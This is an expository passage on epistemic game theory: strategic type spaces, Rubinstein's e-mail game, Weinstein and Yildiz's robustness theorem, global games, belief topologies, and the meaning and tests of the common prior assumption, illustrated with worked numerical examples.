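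Gossner and Veiel prove that there is a unique smallest strategic quotient, which they call the strategic type space. Every strategic quotient has exactly one map onto this space that preserves both the rule and the surviving actions. The types in this space are ICR hierarchies, which list the actions a player has left after each round, starting with round 0.

The hardest step is to show that every such sequence comes from a single belief. A suitable belief might exist for each finite number of rounds without any one belief working for all of them, as in Friedenberg and Keisler's counterexample about common belief in rationality. Gossner and Veiel avoid this problem by replacing the other players' sequences with ones that stop changing after a bounded number of rounds.

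They then prove that a finite automaton generates the sequences. The automaton is a diagram of nodes connected by arrows, and each node carries a set of actions. Following the arrows for ever from a fixed starting node produces a sequence of action sets. The sequences that can be produced this way are exactly the player's strategic types.

Two partial sequences lead to the same node if they can continue in exactly the same ways, so the theorem means that there are only finitely many sets of possible continuations. A player's action set can only shrink, so with five actions it changes at most four times. The waiting times between changes can be arbitrarily long, but Gossner and Veiel prove that they have only finitely many different effects on what can happen next.

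### A game with two actions

In one of Gossner and Veiel's examples, two players each choose a or b, and the state is good or bad. In the good state, each gets 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. In the bad state, each gets 1 more from b than from a, whatever the other player does. A player is therefore willing to choose a only if she believes there is at least a one-half probability that the state is good and the other player chooses a.

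Every player can justify b by expecting the other to choose it too, so no round removes b. In the first round, a survives if the player gives the good state a probability of at least one half. In each later round, a survives if she gives a probability of at least one half to the joint event that the state is good and the other player still has a after the previous round. A player's strategic type is therefore the round in which she loses a, or "never" if she keeps it.

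To see how the rule assigns reduced types, suppose a player believes that

- with probability 0.3, the state is good and the other player never loses a;
- with probability 0.3, the state is good and the other player loses a in round 2;
- with probability 0.4, the state is bad.

She keeps *a* in round 1, because the good state has probability 0.6. She also keeps it in round 2, because in both good cases the other player still has *a* after round 1. After round 2, he still has *a* only in the first case, which has probability 0.3, so she loses *a* in round 3. Her strategic type is 3. Countless other beliefs lead to the same strategic type.

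The automaton has two nodes. The first carries both actions and has arrows to itself and to the second, which carries only b and has an arrow only to itself. A player can stay at the first node for any number of rounds but cannot return after leaving. Every path occurs for some type. For example, suppose type 0 is certain that the state is bad, and each type n above 0 is certain that the state is good and that the other player is type n − 1. Type n then loses a in round n + 1. This chain resembles the e-mail game in the next section.

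The two-signal table shows how many types the reduction merges. Let state 1 be the good state. Type ℓ always loses a in round 1. Type h keeps a in every round if the square of the signals' accuracy is at least one half, and otherwise loses it in round 2. All accuracies from about 71 to 100 percent therefore give the same two strategic types, although each accuracy gives a different pair of points in the universal type space.

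A node sometimes has to record more than the remaining actions. In Gossner and Veiel's other example, the bad state favours b for player 1 but a for player 2. If player 1 loses an action, she is left with b if the round is odd and a if it is even, because a change in one player's options can trigger a change in the other's only in the next round. Each player's automaton therefore has two nodes with both actions, one for odd rounds and one for even, and the player alternates between them as long as she keeps both actions.

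### Fixing the game and the objection about size

This largely answers the complaint that the universal type space is too large to compute with, when the task is to find ICR actions in a given finite game. No computer could list the third-order beliefs, even with rounded probabilities, but in the game with two nodes there are only 2 possible descriptions of a player after one round, 3 after two and 4 after three, without any rounding. A critic could take this as support for the objection, since almost everything in the universal type space is irrelevant to this game.

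But which differences are irrelevant depends on the payoffs. In this game, signals that are right 75 percent of the time give the same strategic types as signals that are right 80 percent of the time. In the investment game, where the threshold is 0.6 instead of 0.5, type h can invest if the signals are 80 percent accurate but not if they are 75 percent accurate. An analyst choosing the rules of an auction, or seeking a result for all games, cannot decide in advance which differences to drop. The universal type space keeps exactly the differences that affect ICR in at least one game.

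Gossner and Veiel also use universality to define the new space. They take the same kind of property that defines the universal type space and apply it to strategic quotients. The type space with this property is very large because it must have room for all the types in every type space, including tiny ones. Strategic quotients already have to cover every possible belief, so the one with this property is the smallest. Without universality, an analyst who wrote down a short list of reduced types could not be sure that it covered every type a player might have.

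Gossner and Veiel, however, construct their space without using Mertens and Zamir's. They build the sequences directly from best replies, and the universal type space appears only as one strategic quotient among others. Universality is therefore more useful for predictions about a single game than Mertens and Zamir's space, which was the first to have that property.

The reduction is also specific to ICR. Equilibria can depend on correlations that a list of surviving actions does not record. IIR can too, as the two-coin example showed. Gossner and Veiel leave open whether finitely many descriptions would be enough for IIR in a fixed game.

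## Small changes in higher-order beliefs

An analyst can learn players' beliefs only roughly, and only up to some finite order. In many games, what the players can rationally do depends on the orders she cannot observe. A game about unreliable e-mail is the best-known example, and a later theorem shows that it is typical.

### The e-mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes two players who want to coordinate, but only one of them learns which game they are playing. Their computers then exchange automatic messages over an unreliable network. The example works with the earlier investment game, where investing pays 2 if the state is 1 and the other player also invests, and loses 3 otherwise. Staying out pays 0.

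The message system below follows a version by Dekel and colleagues, with a loss rate of 0.1:

- The state is 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, and only player 1 sees it.
- If the state is 1, player 1's computer sends player 2 a message.
- Whenever a message arrives, the receiving computer sends a reply.
- Each message has a 0.1 chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

When the first message arrives, player 2 knows that the state is 1. When his reply arrives, player 1 knows that player 2 knows this, and each further message that arrives adds another level of knowledge. In state 1, the computers send ten messages on average.

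If it were common knowledge that the state is 1, both players could invest in equilibrium and get 2 each. With the messages, neither player ever invests. The argument starts with player 1 in state 0, who stays out because investing would lose 3. If player 2 has received no message, either the state is 0, which has probability 0.1, or the state is 1 and the first message was lost, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. He therefore gives state 0 a probability of 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. Even if player 1 always invests in state 1, player 2's expected payoff from investing is 0.474 × 2 − 0.526 × 3 = −0.63, so he stays out.

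Suppose player 1 knows that the state is 1 but has had no reply. Either her message got lost, which has probability 0.1, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. She therefore believes with probability 0.53 that her message got lost, in which case player 2 has heard nothing and stays out. Her expected payoff from investing is again at most −0.63. The same calculation applies to player 2 when he has sent one reply and heard nothing more, then to player 1 after her second message, and so on, so both players stay out even after 1,000 messages.

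A more reliable network does not help the players coordinate on investing. A reply can get lost only if the message before it arrived, so a player waiting for a reply always thinks it more likely that her own message got lost. With a loss rate of α, the probability that her message got lost is 1/(2 − α), which is above one half however small α is. She would invest only if she thought the other player would invest with probability at least 0.6, but her estimate is always below one half. *Faulty Communication* finds that the conclusion also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

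Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, also run the example in the opposite direction. When their payoffs are multiplied by five, state 1 is the same as in the investment game, and in state 2 investing pays 6 if the other player invests and 1 if he does not. The two states are equally likely, player 1's computer sends a message only in state 1, and each message is lost with probability 1/2.

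In state 2, player 1 invests whatever she expects player 2 to do. If player 2 has received no message, he assigns probability 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 to state 2, so his expected payoff from investing is at least 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 3 = 3, and he invests. If player 1 is in state 1 and has had no reply, she assigns probability 2/3 to player 2 having heard nothing and therefore investing. Her expected payoff from investing is at least 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3, so she invests too. The argument continues as before, and everyone invests after any number of messages. The argument requires a less reliable network in this version, because 1/(2 − α) reaches 0.6 only if α is at least one third.

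Even if an analyst has checked the players' beliefs through 100 orders and found nothing that conflicts with common knowledge of state 1, the players could still be types who must stay out or types who must invest.

### Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem

The theorem extends this finding to all finite games that meet a richness condition. Each action of each player must, in some state of nature, be strictly better than that player's other actions, whatever the other players do. In the example, this holds for staying out in state 0 and for investing in state 2.

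Now take any type t in a finite type space and any of its ICR actions, which are those that survive interim correlated rationalizability. Call the action a. For any number of orders k and any tolerance, Weinstein and Yildiz prove that there is a type t′ in some finite type space such that

- t′ has beliefs within the tolerance of t's at each of the first k orders;
- a is the only ICR action of t′;
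- a is also the only ICR action of every type whose hierarchy is close enough to that of t′.

The result still holds if the new type space must have a common prior. Yildiz has also extended it to infinite type spaces.

The proof constructs t′ by changing whom the player thinks she is facing. Suppose it is common knowledge for type t that the state is 1, and we want investing to be the only ICR action for t′. Let type 0 be certain that the state is 2, and let each type n above 0 be certain that the state is 1 and that the other player is type n − 1. Type 0 must invest. Type 1 is certain that the state is 1 and that the other player invests, so she must invest too, and the same reasoning applies to every later type. Type 20 has the same beliefs as t through 20 orders. If type 0 were instead certain that the state is 0, every type would have to stay out.

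The general argument starts with an action a that is the only best reply to some belief about the state and the other player's action. Wherever this belief has the other player choosing b, we replace him with a type who is certain of a state in which b is his best action. The player's belief about the state is unchanged, but she must now expect each of these types to play his one best action, so a is her only ICR action. To preserve second-order beliefs as well, we replace her opponents with types constructed in the previous step, each of whom has the right first-order belief and only one ICR action, and repeating this step preserves one more order each time.

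This requires action *a* to be the only best reply, whereas an ICR action may tie with others. Weinstein and Yildiz break ties by giving a small probability to the state in which *a* is strictly best, so the new beliefs are sometimes close to the original ones rather than identical.

### Why the theorem uses the universal type space

The types t and t′ usually come from different type spaces, so comparing them requires a larger space that contains both. Weinstein and Yildiz use the universal type space T and define closeness in the usual way, by comparing hierarchies order by order. A type's ICR actions depend only on its hierarchy, so each point of T determines a set of ICR actions.

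Weinstein and Yildiz then prove that the types with a single ICR action form an open and dense subset of T. The set is open because any type close enough to one of its members has the same single ICR action. It is dense because every type in T has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. A finite type has several ICR actions exactly when it is on the boundary between regions where different actions are the only ICR action. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that a dense set need not be probable. The rational numbers are dense among the real numbers, but a number drawn uniformly from an interval is almost certain to be irrational.

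An analyst who uses a small type space can miss all this. If the space contains only the type for whom state 1 is common knowledge, that type has no neighbours, and its two ICR actions look like a stable feature of the game. The theorem requires a large collection of hierarchies and a way to compare them. T is a convenient source of both, but the theorem does not require all of it. Weinstein and Yildiz show that the result about open and dense sets also holds within any dense part of T, such as the finite types with a common prior.

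### Consequences for equilibrium refinements

Many games have several equilibria, so game theorists have proposed refinements, rules for selecting among them. When state 1 is common knowledge in the investment game, payoff dominance selects investing, because both players do better in that equilibrium. Risk dominance selects staying out, because it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action.

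Weinstein and Yildiz imagine a researcher who always applies the same refinement but can observe only finitely many orders of belief, with some error. She considers a prediction robust if it holds in every model that fits sufficiently precise observations of this kind. If she predicts investing, the first e-mail game is a counterexample. For a player with many messages, the game fits the researcher's observations, but staying out is the player's only ICR action, so every refinement must select it. If she predicts staying out, the reversed game is a counterexample.

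Under the richness condition, the robust predictions of any equilibrium refinement are exactly those that hold for all interim correlated rationalizable (ICR) actions, so an analyst could make them without the refinement. If a type has only one ICR action, the prediction that it will choose that action is robust, because that action is also the only ICR action of every type close to it.

A researcher can still use a refinement if she assumes that certain facts are common knowledge, but she cannot confirm that assumption by checking more orders of belief. Weinstein and Yildiz suggest that she use ICR to find out which of her predictions hold without it.

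### Global games

Economists had already studied another way to perturb common knowledge, the global game, in which each player sees the state θ with a small private error. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced these games in 1993 with an example in which investing yields θ if both players invest and θ − 1 if only one does, while staying out yields 0. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, both actions are rationalizable.

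Now suppose θ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 2, and each player's signal is uniformly distributed within 0.1 of θ. Except near the ends of the range, a player with signal x expects θ to be x on average. Her expected payoff from investing is therefore x minus the probability that the other player stays out.

If her signal is below 0, she stays out whatever she expects him to do. If it is 0.05, she assigns probability 0.28 to his signal being below 0, so she would lose at least 0.23 on average by investing. The same reasoning rules out investing for all signals below about 0.107. Players with signals slightly above 0.107 must then allow for others staying out below 0.107, which raises the limit to 0.186. Repeating this step raises it to 0.245 and eventually to 0.5. The same argument, starting from high signals, shows that players with signals above 0.5 must invest, so only a player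 whose signal is exactly 0.5 has a choice.

The risk-dominant action is the only one left for almost every signal, however precise the signals are. Carlsson and van Damme took this as a reason to select the risk-dominant equilibrium even when θ is common knowledge.

Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem weakens their argument, because other small perturbations select other actions. In one of Weinstein and Yildiz's examples, based on work by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, the players also see a public signal. As the noise vanishes at suitable rates, the point at which players switch to investing can be close to 0 if the public signal is high enough, and close to 1 if it is low enough. With θ near 0.3 and a high enough public signal, the players might all invest, although risk dominance selects staying out. An analyst who wants to use a global game to choose between equilibria therefore needs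 a reason to believe in its particular information structure.

### Closeness in beliefs and closeness in behaviour

One objection to the theorem is that comparing hierarchies order by order may be the wrong way to judge which types are close. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris compare models by their prior probabilities instead. In the first e-mail game, state 1 has a prior probability of 0.9, so the game is fairly close to one where the state is certain to be 1. In the reversed game, the prior probability is only one half. According to Weinstein and Yildiz, models close in Kajii and Morris's sense can select the risk-dominant action in this example but not the other action.

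A known prior can also help the researcher. Suppose she assigns probability one third to common knowledge of state 1 and one third to each of two e-mail games, one of each kind, with a loss rate of one half. In either e-mail game, the computers have only about a one in a million chance of sending 20 messages. If she finds that knowledge of state 1 extends that far, she can be almost certain that it is common knowledge. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this, but their theorem is about players who have beliefs without an earlier stage in which a known process generated them.

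In *Topologies on types*, Dekel and colleagues measure closeness by behaviour. Suppose we allow players to choose actions that cost them up to some fixed amount in expected payoff compared with their best reply. For each type t, action a and game G, let h(t, a, G) be the smallest such allowance for which a survives every round of ICR. Two types are close if h is nearly the same for both, whatever the action and game. The exact distance between types t and t′ is

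d(t, t′) = Σ βᵐ × sup |h(t, a, G) − h(t′, a, G)|,

where the sum runs over the number of actions m, the supremum is over all actions and games with m actions per player, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The payoffs must stay within a fixed bound.

In the first e-mail game, h, the allowance needed for investing, is 0 for the type with common knowledge of state 1. It is 0.63 for a player who has sent or received any number of messages. As the number of messages grows, the player's beliefs agree with those of the common-knowledge type at more and more orders, but the distance between the two types does not go to zero.

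Dekel and colleagues show that types that converge in behaviour also converge order by order, but the converse fails in the e-mail game. If types converge order by order, an action that survives for all the approximating types also survives for the limit type. Other actions may survive for the limit type too, as they do in the e-mail game.

Under this measure, types with several ICR actions are no longer exceptional. If each of two actions is strictly better than the alternatives against some surviving behaviour, both remain ICR actions for every type close enough in behaviour. The type with common knowledge of state 1 in the investment game is an example.

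### When finite type spaces are good enough

Mertens and Zamir proved that finite types can approximate any type order by order, but types that are close in this sense can still behave differently. Dekel and colleagues prove that finite types can also approximate any type in behaviour. They choose a finite list of games that approximates all the games with a given number of actions, and round h for each type, action and game on the list. This leaves finitely many descriptions of a type. They build a finite type space by choosing one type with each description.

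Their theorem is a better justification for finite type spaces, but the finite types that approximate a given type may have to become more complicated as the number of actions in the game grows. The approximation can fail if it must be equally good for games of every size. Chen and Xiong (2008) construct a type that no sequence of finite types approaches in this stronger sense. Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues show that finite types are nowhere dense in this sense, meaning every region of the universal type space contains a smaller region with no finite types.

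Finite types with a common prior are not enough even for the weaker approximation. Suppose a trade gives player 1 a gain of 1 and player 2 a loss of 2 in state L, and the reverse in state R. A player who offers to trade loses 2 if the other refuses, and a player who refuses gets 0. If each player is certain that the state favours her, and this disagreement is common belief, both can agree to trade.

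With a common prior, the two players cannot both be willing to trade, even if each accepts an expected loss of up to 1/4. Player 1 would have to assign probability at least 7/12 to the state being L and player 2 also trading, because 7/12 × 1 − 5/12 × 2 = −1/4. Player 2 would need the same probability for R. Under the common prior, L and R would then each have probability at least 7/12 given that both players are willing to trade, but the two probabilities cannot add up to more than one. Therefore no finite type with a common prior behaves similarly to the types who trade, although finite types with a common prior can match the trading types' beliefs up to any finite order.

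Weinstein and Yildiz see the two ways of measuring closeness as complementary. Order-by-order closeness describes what a researcher can observe, while closeness in behaviour describes what she would have to know to predict accurately. This is a good reply for the researcher they have in mind, because redefining "close" does not help her tell an e-mail type from a type with common knowledge.

Behavioural closeness is more useful to a modeller who already knows which hierarchy she wants to represent and needs a simpler substitute. But Dekel and colleagues do not describe it in terms of beliefs alone, so she cannot easily check whether a substitute is close enough. Chen and colleagues give a partial description, which requires beliefs to be similar to the same degree at every order. This condition is sufficient for similar behaviour, and also necessary when the type being approximated is finite.

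### Is the richness condition too strong?

The theorem also depends on what the players consider possible. In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta objects that the richness condition makes the robustness test unnecessarily demanding in many settings. The condition means that almost nothing about payoffs is common knowledge, but an analyst may have good reason to think that the players all rule out certain payoffs.

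The investment game shows how much this can matter. If only states 0 and 1 are possible, investing alone always loses 3. Everyone staying out is then an equilibrium in every type space, so a refinement that always selects staying out makes a robust prediction. The reversed e-mail game is no longer a counterexample, because it requires state 2. The original conclusion returns if the players cannot rule out a long chain of beliefs about beliefs that ends with someone who thinks state 2 is likely, even if the players themselves do not.

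The problem can persist without the richness condition. Penta relaxes only some assumptions of common knowledge and obtains a result that includes Weinstein and Yildiz's as a special case. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz find a similar problem in repeated games. For any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she can guarantee herself, some small change in the players' beliefs makes those payoffs the only rationalizable ones. This remains true even if the changed types must believe that the payoff structure of the repeated game and the players' patience are common knowledge.

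### A grain of naiveté

The perturbations so far change beliefs about payoffs, and the players always reason to infinite depth. *All Types Naive and Canny* (Heifetz and Kets, 2012) also allows for doubts about how far other players reason. It cites experimental participants who understood what unlimited reasoning implied for their game but pointed out that not everybody would reason that way.

Such a participant does not belong to the universal type space T, because every type in T is certain that the others reason to infinite depth. Tomasz Strzalecki constructed a universal type space for players who all reason to a finite depth, but that space does not contain her either. Heifetz and Kets therefore construct a larger space. At each order, it includes some hierarchies that stop and others that continue, and beliefs at the next order can be about both. Adding only the finite hierarchies to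 T would leave out players who reason to infinite depth themselves but think that others might not. The new space is universal for type spaces of this kind.

They apply it to the global game. A player with depth 1 has beliefs about θ but does not reason about her opponent, so she cannot rule out any action by the opponent. Both of her own actions therefore survive if her signal is between 0 and 1. A player with depth 2 who is certain that her opponent has depth 1 can take one more step of the argument that led to 0.5, and each further level of depth adds another step. The table shows the signals for which both actions survive if each player is certain that the other's depth is one less than her own.

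| Depth of reasoning | Signals within 0.1 of θ | Signals within 0.01 of θ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.107 to 0.893 | 0.016 to 0.984 |
| 3 | 0.186 to 0.814 | 0.031 to 0.969 |
| 4 | 0.245 to 0.755 | 0.045 to 0.955 |
| Infinite, with common belief in infinite depth | Only 0.5 | Only 0.5 |

More precise signals make each step smaller, because a player thinks her opponent's signal is closer to her own. When signals are within 0.01 of θ, ruling out investing at a signal of 0.25 takes more than 25 steps. For any fixed number of steps, both actions survive at almost all signals between 0 and 1 if the noise is small enough.

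The same is true of some players who reason to infinite depth. If such a player is certain that her opponent has depth 4, she can take only one step more than he can. Another player may be certain that she is facing a player like this one, and so on. So for any number m, there are players who reason to infinite depth, are certain that their opponents do, and are certain that their opponents are certain of this, up to m levels, but who still have two rationalizable actions when the noise is small enough. Heifetz and Kets call the remaining doubt a "grain of naiveté". *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* (Heifetz 2019) extends the result to cases where finite depth is only an "extremely remote rumor".

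In their later paper on robust multiplicity, Heifetz and Kets show that a type can still have several rationalizable actions after small changes in beliefs. They also show that for some models with a grain of naiveté, every strict equilibrium (one in which each type would lose by changing its action) is robust. A researcher with such a model can again use payoff dominance or risk dominance to choose between equilibria.

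Heifetz, who wrote the 2002 chapter with Aumann, uses a universal type space as a tool here. The space makes explicit the assumption of common belief in infinite depth, which an analyst working within T could easily overlook, and can be used to study what happens when that assumption holds only approximately. Particular examples in the global game need only a few types, but showing that a prediction survives all small changes in beliefs and depth requires a space that includes all those changes.

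The result is consistent with Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem. Under common belief in infinite depth, a type with several rationalizable actions still has types arbitrarily close to it that have only one. Heifetz and Kets's robust models require the chain of beliefs to end with players who stop reasoning, and a researcher who observes only finitely many orders of belief may be unable to tell whether it does.

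Their conclusion also depends on how the players at the end of the chain behave. They assume that a player with depth 1 thinks her opponent might do anything, in the spirit of experimental models in which the least sophisticated players choose at random. If players with depth 1 instead expected an opponent to choose each action with equal probability, they would invest when their signals are above 0.5 and stay out when they are below. This would greatly restrict what players with greater depth could do, and the risk-dominant action could again be the only prediction.

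## What a common prior means when there is no earlier stage

A common prior is a single probability distribution from which every type's belief follows by conditioning on that type. In the two-signal example, it is the lottery that draws the state and then the two signals. Most applied models assume a common prior, and some well-known results depend on it. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and the probabilities they now assign to an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.

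The common prior assumption is easy to understand if the lottery took place and everyone knew the odds. But under genuine incomplete information, there may never have been a moment when the players shared the same beliefs. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) argues that if the model's states are only notation for belief hierarchies, the earlier stage is meaningless, and so is an assumption about what the players believed then. If the earlier stage is real, Gul considers the theory "distinctively non-Bayesian".

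In 1987 Aumann claimed that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view. To support the common prior, he appealed to the Harsanyi doctrine, which holds that people's beliefs should differ only because their information differs. Gul criticised Aumann's claim, and Aumann defended the common prior in a reply. The doctrine gives a reason to assume a common prior, but it does not explain what that assumption means for players who never had the same information. To explain this, theorists had to restate the assumption as a property of the players' present beliefs.

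### Finding a prior in present beliefs

According to Lipman's *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (2003), Mertens and Zamir showed that the players' complete belief hierarchies determine whether their beliefs are consistent, meaning that the beliefs could have come from a common prior.

*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) analyses in detail an example of Gul's that shows how to check for a common prior. Player 1 knows whether it is raining. Player 2 does not, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Player 1 considers these two probabilities equally likely, whether or not it is raining. All of this is common belief.

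| State | Weather | Player 2's probability of rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Rain | 0.4 |
| B | Rain | 0.5 |
| C | Dry | 0.4 |
| D | Dry | 0.5 |

Each type's belief fixes the relative prior probabilities of the states it considers possible. When it rains, player 1 considers A and B equally likely, so a common prior must give them the same probability. When player 2 gives rain a probability of 0.5, he considers B and D equally likely, and when it is dry, player 1 considers C and D equally likely. A common prior must therefore give all four states the same probability. But when player 2 gives rain a probability of 0.4, he considers C one and a half times as likely as A, so there is no common prior.

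### A bet that both players accept

The simplest case without a common prior has two states and one type for each player. In Lipman's example, player 1 owns an asset worth either 1 or 2. She thinks it is worth 1 with probability 2/3, player 2 thinks it is worth 1 with probability 1/3, and they commonly believe that these are their beliefs. Player 1 values the asset at 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, and player 2 values it at 5/3. If he buys it for 3/2, each expects to gain 1/6. The sale is in effect a bet, because one player gains exactly what the other loses.

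In a finite type space, two players have a common prior if and only if there is no bet that, by common belief, both expect to win. Stephen Morris proved a version of this in 1994. Yossi Feinberg proved it independently while looking for a definition of common priors that did not refer to an earlier stage. His paper *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors* (2000) presents it as the converse of Aumann's agreement theorem.

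A common prior rules out such a bet. If every type of player 1 expects to gain, then the average of those expected gains, weighted by the prior, is positive. The same holds for player 2, but his gains are her losses, so the two averages cannot both be positive.

For the converse, player 1's possible priors are the weighted averages of her types' beliefs, which form a convex set. Player 2 has a similar set, and a common prior is a distribution in both sets. If the sets do not overlap, a flat surface separates them, and its equation gives an amount for one player to pay the other in each state so that both expect to gain.

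In Gul's example, suppose player 2 pays player 1 a price of 11.5 and receives 0 in state A, 22 in B, 20 in C and 2 in D. Player 1 expects to pay out (0 + 22)/2 = 11 if it is raining and (20 + 2)/2 = 11 if it is dry. Player 2 expects to receive 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12 if he gives rain a probability of 0.4, and (22 + 2)/2 = 12 if he gives it 0.5. Each therefore expects a gain of 0.5 in every state. Aumann's theorem about the probabilities of events cannot be used to detect this disagreement, because there is no uncertain event for which both players' probabilities are common belief.

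Bonanno and Nehring use this result to answer Gul. If the players' entire beliefs are commonly believed, having a common prior means having the same beliefs. Otherwise, they say, it means that the players agree about every aspect of their beliefs that is commonly believed, such as the expected value of a payment. I think this answers the charge that the assumption is meaningless. But it gives no reason to think that real players satisfy the assumption, and the bet in Gul's example would be hard to arrange because settling it requires finding out what player 2 believes.

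Bonanno and Nehring are less sure that it is natural to describe a common prior as agreement when there are three or more players. The result then concerns payments that add up to zero, with each player expecting a gain from her own, so the players disagree about several payments instead of one.

False beliefs also complicate the definition. In the two-signal example, the expert is a type of player 1 who has seen that the state is 1. She and a player 2 of type h would both expect to gain from a bet on the state at suitable odds, because she gives state 1 a probability of 1 and he gives it 0.8. But player 2 is certain that player 1 is not an expert, so it is not common belief that both expect to gain. By the test, there is therefore a common prior, the original lottery, which gives the expert probability zero. Bonanno and Nehring show that for a common prior to give the actual situation positive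 probability, the players' beliefs must also be correct, and the players must commonly believe that they are.

Theorists still disagree about such details. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, ask how a prior should be defined, even in finite models.

### Repeated expectations

We can infer from the absence of an acceptable bet that a common prior exists, but not what it is. Samet (1998), in *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors*, gives a test that determines both. We ask Eve what return she expects on a stock, then ask Adam what he expects Eve's answer to be, then ask Eve what she expects Adam's answer to be, and so on. We start a second sequence by asking Adam about the stock. Samet proves that both sequences converge and that their limits are common knowledge. If there is a common prior, both limits equal the expected return under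 that prior. If there is none, the limits differ for at least one quantity we could ask about.

In the two-signal example, type h's repeated expectations about state 1 were 0.8, 0.608, 0.539 and so on, and type ℓ's were 0.2, 0.392, 0.461 and so on. Both sequences approach 0.5, the probability of state 1 in the lottery. In Lipman's example, the sequence that starts with player 1's valuation stays at 4/3, and the one that starts with player 2's stays at 5/3.

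Samet proves the theorem by treating the players' beliefs as a random process. The process starts in some state, moves to a state drawn from player 1's belief there, then to one drawn from player 2's belief in the new state, and keeps alternating. A distribution over states is a prior for player 1 exactly when her draws leave it unchanged. After many draws the starting state no longer matters, so the expected value of any quantity approaches a constant. If there is a common prior, neither player's draws change it, so the distribution of the state converges to it whichever player's belief is used first. Samet assumes that each player always gives the true state positive probability, which rules out the expert.

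The condition must hold for every quantity, including those that depend on the players' beliefs. Gul's example has no common prior, yet both sequences of expectations about rain give 0.45. If we start with player 2, the probability of rain is 0.4 or 0.5, and player 1 expects it to be 0.45. If we start with player 1, her probability is 1 or 0, player 2 expects it to be 0.4 or 0.5, and player 1 expects player 2's expectation to be 0.45. For the payments in the bet, however, one sequence stays at 11 and the other at 12.

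In *Higher-Order Expectations*, Golub and Morris (2017) study the case where the questions are only about states of nature and the expectations built up from them. If the order of these questions never matters, the players satisfy a weaker condition than having a common prior, because an expectation is a single number and omits much of what a player believes.

Heifetz (2006), in *The positive foundation of the common prior assumption*, shows that the players' full beliefs about basic facts and about each other are enough to detect when there is no common prior. He does this with a countable list of questions about those beliefs. He and Aumann had already included a characterization of common priors in their chapter *Incomplete Information*.

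### Infinite type spaces

Feinberg's result extends to infinite type spaces that meet a compactness condition, and he gives an example in which it fails without that condition. In *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, Hellman (2012) works out what remains true when there are countably many states. An improper prior assigns weights to the states that may sum to infinity.

- If there is a common prior, the players cannot agree on a bet with bounded stakes.
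- If there is not even a common improper prior, they can.
- If there is a common improper prior but no ordinary one, they can in some type spaces and not in others.

With small changes, Samet's test still works for ordinary priors in countable spaces. But Halpern (2002) proves in *Characterizing the common prior assumption* that no formula in his logical language can distinguish infinite spaces with a common prior from those without one.

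Robert Simon found a stranger case in 2000, a type space that has a common prior although none of its smallest belief-closed parts has one. Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, describe a version by Ehud Lehrer and Samet. The state is a point on one of four line segments in the plane. Player 1 learns its horizontal coordinate and player 2 its vertical one. Each player is left with two possible points and considers them equally likely. The uniform distribution over the four segments is a common prior.

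Starting from one point, we can list the states that matter to the players there. Player 1 considers one other point possible, player 2 would consider yet another possible if that were the true state, and so on. The segments are arranged so that every four steps move the point by a fixed irrational fraction of the way around a circle. The point never returns to where it started, so the list is infinite in both directions. A common prior on this list would have to give neighbouring states equal probabilities, since some player considers them equally likely. All the states would then have the same probability, which is impossible because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one.

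The players can also bet within such a list. Suppose the stakes at successive states are …, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1.75, …, always growing but never reaching 2, and the players take turns winning. The turns can be arranged so that, of any two states a player considers possible, she wins in the one with the larger stake. Both players then expect to gain at every state on the list. Heifetz had conjectured that players would consistently refuse to bet in cases like this, and Hellman and Levy use a bet of this kind to disprove the conjecture.

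The common prior rules out combining these bets into one for the whole space. Defining such a bet would require a measurable rule that chooses a starting state on every list, and no such rule exists here. Hellman and Levy prove that in spaces where such a rule does exist, and where each type considers only countably many states possible, a common prior for the whole space gives one for almost every smallest belief-closed part. Such a rule exists, for example, when a number comes from a normal distribution, player 1 learns how far it is from 0, and player 2 learns how far it is from −1. Each list then contains exactly one number from 0 to 1, which can serve as the starting state.

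### What finite orders of belief reveal

Lipman asks whether an analyst who knows only finitely many orders of belief could discover that players have no common prior. She could if, for example, player 1 is certain that the asset is worth 1 and certain that player 2 gives this probability zero, since these beliefs cannot come from a common prior. Lipman proves that in finite models the analyst could find only this kind of evidence. If it is common belief that no player rules out anything another considers possible, then for any finite order she chooses, some model with a common prior matches the players' beliefs up to that order.

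His construction makes copies of the states. To match the beliefs in his asset example through the second order, we can use eight states that are equally likely under the common prior. The asset is worth 1 in four of them, L1 to L4, and 2 in the other four, H1 to H4. Each player learns only which of the following groups contains the true state.

| Player 1's groups | Her valuation | Player 2's groups | His valuation |
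| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1, L2, H1 | 4/3 | L1, H1, H2 | 5/3 |
| L3, L4, H2 | 4/3 | L2, H3, H4 | 5/3 |
| H3, H4 | 2 | L3, L4 | 1 |

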